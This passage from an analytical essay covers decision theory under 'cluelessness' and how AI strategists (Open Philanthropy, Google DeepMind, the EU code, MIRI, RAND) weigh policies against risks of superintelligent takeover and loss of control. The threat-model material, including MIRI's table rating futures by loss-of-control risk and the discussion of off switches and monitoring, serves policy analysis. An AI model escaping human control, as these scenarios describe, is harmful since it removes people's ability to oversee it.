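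DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can defend the 51%. Wars and elections depend on social forces that forecasters have seen before, but whether an AI regulation helps or hinders a superintelligence in locking in bad values permanently depends on things nobody has seen. He also cites the huge disagreements among skilled forecasters about AI risk, like those in the 2022 tournament. He grants that the forecasting record counts in favour of our guesses, but the biases in what we notice count against them, and he sees no principled way to weigh the two. A supporter of Lewis could reply that biases of unknown direction make a guess noisier without making it useless. DiGiovanni would then ask why the biases should cancel out on average, which returns to the two sides' disagreement about symmetry.

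### Where does cluelessness begin?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the argument may prove too much. Even simple decisions involve vague models and unforeseen possibilities, and we are presumably not clueless about those decisions. These features therefore can't be enough to make us clueless about the wider good.

DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. People become clueless when their comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse model. Any reasonable choice gives the same answer about the sandwich, but he thinks different choices give opposite answers about the whole future.

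Better theory might therefore make some decisions possible again. One reader asked him whether people would still be clueless about building a movement for AI safety if they had a good theory of how movements shape powerful technologies. He suspected they would, because the theory would also have to cover what happens after superintelligence, and perhaps influences from parts of the universe nobody can observe. But he accepted that enough information and modelling could in principle solve the problem, even without directly observing the outcome, which means that research could overturn the empirical premise.

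*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story from 2026, explores where cluelessness begins. Passengers try to leave a train before it crosses into a country where people's preferences about the wider good are no better justified than their opposites. At the first stop, the choice is whether to press a button guaranteed to wipe out humanity. At the next, it is whether to stop a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone. At one much later stop, it is whether to persuade the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

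Each stop adds ways a well-intended action could do harm. If humanity survived the superintelligence's attack, it might become more careful, so preventing the attack could in theory increase later risk. The story compares this to putting out every small forest fire, which makes the next one worse. The effect seems negligible at the second stop but is harder to dismiss after a few more. The character who defends DiGiovanni's view gets off before any realistic choice, though she can't say exactly where the border is.

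DiGiovanni's general conclusion faces a more serious difficulty than a blurred border, which "tall" also has, because it requires that no comparison be justified between any realistic pair of actions. Some governments, for example, could either campaign for nuclear disarmament or deliberately provoke a nuclear war. A critic who justified just one such comparison would refute the general conclusion, though this would not help a strategist choose between Restrict and Prepare.

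*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, the view that we can't know there is a world outside our minds. If people could believe only what they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would believe almost nothing. DiGiovanni asks only for more reason to accept one ranking than its opposite, not for proof. He also thinks intuition is a poor guide to these rankings, because nobody can see directly that a policy improves the whole future. We can trust that a table exists without refuting the sceptic, but our confidence in an AI policy has to come from what we believe about its effects.

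### Simulated agents that learn by acting

*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests the dispute with computer simulations. The software engineer who submitted the essay says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote all of it, including the code, and that he reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. It gets noisy feedback on any project it tries. The table shows the average total over 300 runs.

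| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---:|
| Precise | Uses a single set of credences | About 661 |
| Free picker | Uses a range of credences and picks at random among the options that no rival beats throughout it | About 670 |
| Cautious | Uses the same range, but takes the safe option unless a project looks good at every credence | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project | Near 0 |

The cautious agent never tried a project, so it got no evidence and its range stayed wide. The free picker began with eleven options it couldn't rank, had fewer than two left on average by the hundredth step, and ended with one.

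The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, an agent that followed its best guess did no better than one that tossed a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. The simulation's result is not very surprising, because the guess was made independent of the truth, and Lewis claims that real guesses are not independent of it.

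In the third simulation, an agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one, which is either worth 2 per step or harmful. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 once and goes back. With only 10 steps, exploring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 84%. With 100 steps the threshold is 34%, and with 500 it is 9%. Under maximality, even an agent whose credence in success ranges from 15% to 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better at every credence in that range.

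This improves on the argument that people must choose something, because it uses DiGiovanni's own kind of rule. He replied that he had never recommended doing nothing, only denied that there was an impartial reason to prefer anything else. He added that noticing some new considerations falls far short of noticing all those that could change the sign of a decision, and that nobody knows how many steps we have. With 250 steps, the essay's threshold is 17%, which is above the bottom of the agent's range, so the agent is clueless again.

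The simulation's result also depends on its assumptions that a bad first experience causes a fixed loss and that the agent can always go home. Gans's model of learning through use similarly supports experimenting when people can reverse adoption, but supports it much less when they can't. If people lost control of an advanced AI, nobody would be left to apply what was learned. The essay therefore makes a good case for experiments from which people can recover, such as trying out a reporting rule, but a weak one for releasing a powerful model to see what happens.

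### A competition for critics

Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited essays against the argument in June 2026, offering $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique. Aldred (2026, *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*) reports that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and DiGiovanni's collaborator Jesse Clifton, did not award the large prize, and the essays did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own work, so the verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound. But the judges published their objections, which others can assess.

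The winning essay argues that even someone who accepts maximality can exclude more options than DiGiovanni thinks. Suppose a strategist has no idea whether some claim is true. One option saves 100 lives if it is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither of the first two is better than the third at every credence in the claim. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives on average whether or not the claim is true, so the strategist has a reason to reject the third.

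In general, if an option isn't the best at any credence, some lottery over the other options beats it at every credence. In the toy example, when Prepare's payoff was uncertain, no single option beat doing nothing throughout the range. But a lottery with a 65% chance of Restrict and a 35% chance of Spread has the same expected value as the 65/35 split of effort, which helps in both worlds, so doing nothing is ruled out again. This works only if the other payoffs are known. If Restrict might achieve nothing in the unbounded world, the lottery would no longer beat doing nothing on every assumption.

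The essay advises choosing an action that is best at some credence, such as the one you would give if forced to name a number. One judge called this very thin support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best at one credence and terrible at another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. In the toy example with firm payoffs, Restrict, Spread and Prepare are each best somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, so the advice permits all three. Preferring the lottery is also somewhat odd, because once the strategist has drawn Restrict or Spread, they again hold an option that fails to beat doing nothing at some credences in the range.

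Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality is too abrupt. If a thousand credences favour one option over another and a single outlier disagrees, the rule leaves the two options unranked, just as it would if the credences had split evenly. He would rather measure how strongly the credences favour each option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

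With *p* between 0.1 and 0.6, the midpoints are 8.5 for Prepare, 7.5 for Restrict and −8 for Spread. Prepare's score is 1/15, or about 0.07, against Restrict and 16.5/22.5, or about 0.73, against Spread. These scores seem to describe the strategist's position better than saying that none of the three beats the others. But the comparison between Prepare and Restrict depends on the top of the range. They would tie if it were 0.65 instead of 0.6, and Restrict would be ahead if it were any higher. The judges made a similar objection. In practice the ends of the range are so vague that even the degree of support may be unclear. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will stay unclear, but expects far fewer than under maximality.

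The judges also noted that adding the same background event to both options can reverse the formula's ranking. Vinding gives an example with four credences.

| | Credence 1 | Credence 2 | Credence 3 | Credence 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
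| B with the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The event affects both options equally, yet including it changes the leading option from A to B. Vinding replies that people may reasonably care about the total outcome, and that maximality has even less attractive results. This reversal would be awkward for AI policy, since a strategist might have to change their mind about a licensing law because of an uncertainty that the law doesn't affect.

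### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

Under *bracketing*, people who are clueless about an action's total effect can still decide by the part they can judge. Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and two colleagues developed this method in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). For example, someone who gives to a malaria charity can expect to help certain children but has no idea whether distant generations will gain or lose. If they bracket out the distant generations, they have a reason to give.

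Bracketing has two main versions, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a policy costs Ann 1 for certain. Either Ben or Carla will gain 10 and the other will lose 5, but the strategist has no basis for judging who will gain. In *bottom-up* bracketing, the strategist considers each person separately. Ben and Carla might each gain or lose, so the strategist sets both aside. That leaves only Ann, who loses, so the strategist rejects the policy. In *top-down* bracketing, the strategist looks for the largest group with a clear total. All three people together gain 4, so the strategist accepts the policy.

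The other essay to share second prize defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a total shouldn't override Ann's claim when nobody else has a clear claim against her. This is attractive, but bottom-up bracketing ignores a certain net gain to Ben and Carla. The result also depends on how the strategist describes people. If we call whoever gains 10 "the winner" and whoever loses 5 "the loser", the policy certainly helps the winner and harms the loser, so every verdict is clear and the strategist accepts the policy. One judge raised this kind of problem with the essay, using the example of a person defined by how well off they would be.

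A strategist could also bracket by places or moments instead of people, which may change the answer. DiGiovanni thinks people decide arbitrarily which effects to group together as ones they can weigh. He was more sympathetic to the bottom-up version after reading the essay, though he thought moments in a person's life were an even better unit than whole lives. He doubted any well-justified version would give much guidance. The malaria charity probably helps some distant people and harms others, and if those effects are clear for each person, bracketing doesn't remove them.

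Even if these problems have solutions, bracketing would be a poor way to judge some AI policies. Suppose Restrict delays medicines for patients alive today, and nobody can tell whether it makes a loss of control more or less likely. Someone who brackets out the loss of control will reject Restrict, because the harm to patients is the only effect left to count. DiGiovanni suggests that people who accept bracketing should arguably put near-term causes first. That may be right for donors, but a government that brackets out a possible catastrophe sets aside the main reason for considering restrictions.

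*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) considers a simpler option, which is to assume that the argument is wrong. If the argument is correct, people have no good reason to choose anything, so they lose nothing by making that assumption. DiGiovanni answers that they still have reasons that don't depend on the total effect, such as honesty and compassion. He has suggested bracketing moral views much as one brackets effects, so that people rely on other values where impartial altruism gives no verdict. For an AI company, those values clearly rule out lying to an auditor. They help a government much less in choosing between Restrict and Prepare, since honest and compassionate people support both.

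## Which methods AI strategists use and where they disagree

People who fund, build or regulate AI have to choose between policies even if philosophers never agree on how to compare them. Few strategists name their decision rule, so readers usually have to infer it from the reasons they give. Their choices alone are weak evidence, because different rules can lead to the same choice. In the toy example, someone who picks Prepare could be following minimax regret or maximin, looking for a robust option, or maximising expected value with *p* between 1/6 and 3/8.

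### A funder unsure which goals do good

In about 2015, Open Philanthropy began funding AI governance, which is work on the laws, norms and institutions that shape AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work, wrote in 2021 that he found it hard to spend the money well. He wanted to fund *intermediate goals*, which are more specific than "prevent an AI catastrophe" but broader than a single project. For most of them, his team could not tell whether the goal was worth the money, or even whether it would do more good than harm. He had discussed these goals with experienced colleagues for hundreds of hours and found very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. This is close to the question of whether Restrict has a positive or negative sign.

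His team did consider a few goals clearly worth pursuing, including some lines of alignment research and making people more aware of how hard it is to be confident that an AI system is safe. Much of the other money went to research on which goals were good, and to scholarships, career advice and training. He advised people entering the field to consider spending years building credibility, so that they could act once the right strategy was clearer.

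Muehlhauser's stated rule is to fund a project only if its expected benefit per dollar exceeds a threshold. But his advice to newcomers depends mostly on option value, because a trusted official can support whichever policy later turns out to be right. Worldview diversification, the funder's way of dividing money between causes, does not help here, because the doubt is about what to do within a single cause.

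One reader replied that some good goals were fairly easy to find, such as making sure that officials are well equipped to decide about AI. Muehlhauser answered that even goals like this lacked consensus, though in some cases critics thought they would make little difference, not that they would do harm. Some of the disagreement over measures like Prepare was therefore about how large the effect would be, not whether it would be good or bad.

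### What surveys of specialists show

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023. In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker contacted 229 people they believed knew about AI governance from a *longtermist* point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. Of these, 107 replied. The researchers asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. They also asked for respondents' overall plan for managing advanced AI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they expected AI to transform the world.

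The funding question could reveal whether specialists disagree about whether a goal helps or harms, since someone who thinks a goal does harm will not want anyone to fund it. However, Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow a policy on sharing the results, and its public announcement gives no figures for any goal, so readers cannot tell from the announcement how often specialists disagreed about this.

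The survey is also out of date. One of its authors later noted that it was done before ChatGPT appeared, so today's readers may notice odd omissions. Muehlhauser's position had changed by April 2023, when he published 12 tentative ideas for American AI policy.

Specialists seem to agree more easily about safety practices than about strategy. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey* (2023), found overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for many practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. People can support a test whether or not they expect AI progress to level off, because it restricts nobody until it finds a problem.

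A more recent survey asked 59 leading figures in work on existential risk for their views before a private meeting in February 2026. Of these, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. The organisers also reported that participants broadly agreed in their memos that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one will arrive.

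That is good evidence that robustness appeals to this group, but the organisers chose whom to invite. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The survey asked only which problems should get more or fewer resources, so someone who wanted less spending on a problem may still have thought the work did good.

### Planning on no ceiling at human level

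Among AI developers, Google DeepMind has explained its assumptions in unusual detail. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how the company plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They assume that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people, and they give three reasons:

1. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, was 2882. With that gap, the program should score about 98.8% against him.
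2. AI systems are becoming more general, so they should surpass people at more and more tasks. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess, but a single language model can now write code, solve mathematical problems and interpret images.
3. The researchers looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and did not find one. Many of the systems that outperform people also work quite differently from people, so they may not share human limits.

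The first reason shows that human performance is not the upper limit on every task. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about forecasting elections or persuading people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think humans already do almost as well as possible. The third reason depends on how well the researchers searched, and they call their evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

All three reasons concern ability, not power. Shah and colleagues come closer to addressing power when they point out that AI with only human abilities could achieve far more than people do if it ran much faster and in many copies. If they are right, a limit on AI ability at the human level would be less reassuring than it sounds.

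Assuming no ceiling at human level is also different from planning for an unbounded world. DeepMind's plan is for AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it may still work if AI goes moderately beyond that. New dangers that only a superintelligence would bring are left for later research. (The researchers think some of that research will be done by AI systems that people have already aligned.)

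Shah and colleagues recommend different methods for different harms. For most risks, they favor releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. They warn that early regulation can backfire, and cite the removal of economic controls on American airlines, which brought large benefits without making flying less safe. They call for precaution when a harm might devastate humanity, because nobody can wait to observe such a harm before acting. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

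Precautionary measures based on little evidence are more likely to do harm, so the researchers propose acting now on risks from AI abilities they can already foresee and deferring other risks until they know more. They also prefer safeguards that developers can add to current systems at short notice, because they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

They call their method precaution, but part of their reasoning is closer to robustness because they consider what would happen if they were wrong. If AI progress nearly stopped, much of their research would become less relevant, but they think their approach would "fail relatively gracefully" because AI would also be less dangerous. In the toy example's terms, they expect little regret in the bounded world, though they don't calculate it. They expect more trouble if a new kind of AI replaced the current one, because many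 of their plans wouldn't fit it.

This reasoning works well for a company's research and safeguards, because the company loses only money and some convenience if they prove unnecessary. It would be much harder to apply to a licensing law, which could keep harming competition for years after AI progress had levelled off.

### Official bodies and the evidence dilemma

The *evidence dilemma* is a term from a series of scientific reports that governments requested at an AI safety summit in 2023. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared.

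The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that early measures might be harmful and that ineffective ones might become entrenched. This small change in wording is important because a harmful measure makes the outcome worse, rather than just wasting effort as an unnecessary one does.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not tell governments how to resolve the dilemma. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, and they give no odds in their summary. The contributors included Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, along with researchers who worry far more about superintelligence. They did not have to agree with every statement, but a group with such different views could hardly base the text on an assumption about whether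 AI progress will level off.

They name no decision rule, but the measures they describe fit robustness and reversibility. They favour layers of safeguards, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail 0.1% of the time, though the advantage shrinks if they share a weakness. They also want societies to be able to absorb the incidents that safeguards fail to prevent, and they point out that nobody can undo an open release.

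The 2025 edition mentioned two partial solutions to the dilemma. Some companies' plans require stronger safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the developer can then continue under the first kind of plan but must wait under the second.

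The European Union gives precaution an official role. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign accept the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. They should therefore consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. Extrapolating these trends assumes no limit to progress unless someone adds one, so at this stage the code favours forecasts of further progress.

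However, the companies also agree that their efforts should be proportionate to the risk. Precaution therefore affects which dangers they look for, and the size of each risk affects how much they do about it. This approach is much milder than Tokson's proposal to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad.

The drafters also wanted the code to be easy to correct, so they recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They were already worried about the cut-off in the AI Act, which presumes that a model is in the highest-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Only a handful of models had passed that level when the law was adopted, but the drafters cite estimates that hundreds will within a few years. A rule meant for the most advanced models could then burden many ordinary ones, which is the kind of entrenchment that Bengio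 and colleagues warn about.

### Campaigners who are almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state their position on superintelligence in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People this confident hardly need a decision method, because the choice of method matters mainly to those who take both worlds seriously. At *p* = 0.95, Restrict has an expected value of 37.5, Prepare 14.5 and Spread −56. If someone leaves out the bounded world entirely, maximin and minimax regret also lead to Restrict.

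But they are confident about more than *p*. Someone could be just as sure that AI will far exceed human ability and still think people will manage to control it, which would make Restrict less attractive.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates four possible futures by how dangerous each is. It gives the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which does not speak for the whole institute.

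| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, followed by a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The halt does at least as well as every other future in every column. If these four dangers are all that matter, anyone who accepts the ratings can therefore prefer the halt without using probabilities. The team then rules out the other three futures because it considers their risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

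But the conclusion depends mostly on the ratings. A reader who expects alignment to go well would change the first column and might reach a different conclusion. The team also lists the difficulty of achieving a halt and the delay to AI's benefits separately, so the top row seems to describe a halt that succeeds. A government that tried and failed to arrange one could end up in one of the other rows, having wasted years it might have used to prepare.

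### The methods compared

The table separates the rules strategists state from those their reasoning suggests. It includes Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy and Amodei's proposals for slowing frontier AI.

| Actor | Stated rule | Implied method | Assumed ceiling | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser (2021) | Expected benefit per dollar above a threshold | Option value | Unsettled | Research, training and building credibility |
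| Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind | Precaution for severe harms | Robustness; defer what nobody can yet foresee | None at human level | Safeguards and alignment research by developers |
| Bengio and colleagues | No formal rule | Robustness and reversibility | Left open | No recommendation |
| European Commission | Precaution and proportionality | Triggers tied to levels of risk | None assumed when identifying risks | Duties that grow with the risk |
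| Narayanan and Kapoor | Robustness | Burden of proof on restrictions | Ability keeps rising, but power is limited | Resilience and open release |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No formal rule | Near-certainty about one world | None near human level | Nobody builds superintelligence |
| MIRI's governance team | Reject unacceptable risks of catastrophe | Option value | None near human level | Off switch, followed by a halt |
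| Amodei | No formal rule | Conditional limits | None that prevents rapid self-improvement | A federal law to slow frontier AI |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Avoid strategic disaster on any path to AGI | Robustness and option value | Left open | Make second place safe |

Robustness and option value are the most common methods, probably because people can use them without agreeing on *p*. Minimax regret does not appear in the table, even though it was designed for problems without agreed odds.

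The ceiling that strategists assume for AI capability also predicts their policies less well than the toy example might suggest. DeepMind and MIRI both reject a ceiling at human level, yet DeepMind is trying to build AGI and MIRI wants the world to stop developing it. Their dispute, and several others, must therefore depend on something other than the assumed ceiling.

### Whether to state a credence

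In his 2021 account, Muehlhauser guessed that if the most important decisions about AI came before 2100, they would probably fall in a period lasting 2 to 15 years and beginning between 2025 and 2060. He gave no argument for these figures there. But a funder still has to choose between spending money and saving it, and readers can challenge a stated guess more easily than a hidden one. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing laws on guesses like this, but not to using them for private decisions.

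The two positions are therefore compatible as long as funders stay out of public policy. They conflict when a funder pays for a campaign to change the law, because the funder's guess then influences policy without anyone having had to defend it in public.

The EU code offers a partial compromise by having companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk reached by their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, so these estimates would pass their test if regulators kept a record of the results.

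### Whether it is worse to act too early or too late

Shah and colleagues worry that research on distant dangers will produce safeguards that prove unworkable or unnecessary. They think safeguards are much easier to design once people know how an ability will arise, so they prefer to deal with superintelligence later. MIRI's governance team considers that delay far too dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team argues that the field understands little or nothing about how AI systems work and cannot reliably control them, and that a halt might have to last for decades.

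AI strategists disagree mainly about whether a warning will come in time. DeepMind's plan assumes that AI won't suddenly become much more capable unless developers sharply increase computing power or research effort. If so, researchers would have a chance to notice each danger before it becomes serious. The plan allows for progress to become very fast, because Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research at roughly the same rate as research on making AI more capable, though they admit that this balance might not last.

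If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, a danger that would have been five years away arrives in six months, and safety researchers complete five years' work in that time. The researchers may keep up, but a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would act too late. DeepMind's argument is therefore stronger for safeguards that a company can install on its own than for those that need a government. The two-stage example represents this problem as *q*, the chance that limits come too late.

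If alignment research needs stronger models to study, the long halt MIRI proposes could also hold back the work that would make it safe to resume. MIRI's governance team sees the halt as time for the field to mature, but it cannot say how much time would be enough.

### Which acts people can undo

Both sides accept that publishing a model is permanent, but they disagree about what else is lost. MIRI's governance team argues that each release can increase the number of groups able to do advanced AI research, which makes it harder to organise a pause later. On this view, an open release can remove a policy option even if the model never harms anyone.

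Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the option ever existed, because they expect other countries to catch up within months. They worry more about competition, because a few companies with years of legal protection might be hard to challenge afterwards.

In the two-stage example, the value of being able to impose limits after a warning depends heavily on enforcement. If the limits would certainly work, this ability is worth 20 in the unbounded world, which gives an average of 6 at *p* = 0.3. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of working, and otherwise achieved no more than Prepare, the average would be 0.6. Two people can therefore agree on *p*, and agree that a release is permanent, but place very different values on the ability it destroys.

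Evidence could narrow this disagreement. Governments could test whether they can track advanced chips, and researchers can measure how quickly other developers catch up with the best models. Neither requires knowing how capable AI will eventually become.

### Whether shared measures are enough

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) try to turn polarised arguments into practical plans. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs conditions in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and an international security system that keeps rival countries stable enough to create those conditions.

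MIRI's governance team also looks for common ground, arguing that the off switch would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape control, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats to national security. But it thinks measures short of an eventual halt leave too great a risk of catastrophe. The joint statement from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps left open whether the measures both camps support would be enough.

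Predd and colleagues can reasonably call their two conditions prerequisites, because a prerequisite only has to be necessary. The harder problem is that people can support the same institution for incompatible reasons. RAND's researchers would want a stable security system to help people learn to live with advanced AI, while MIRI's team would want it to prevent anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to control it. Governments could begin monitoring large data centres without settling this disagreement, but they would have to settle it when a developer asked for permission to train a more powerful model.
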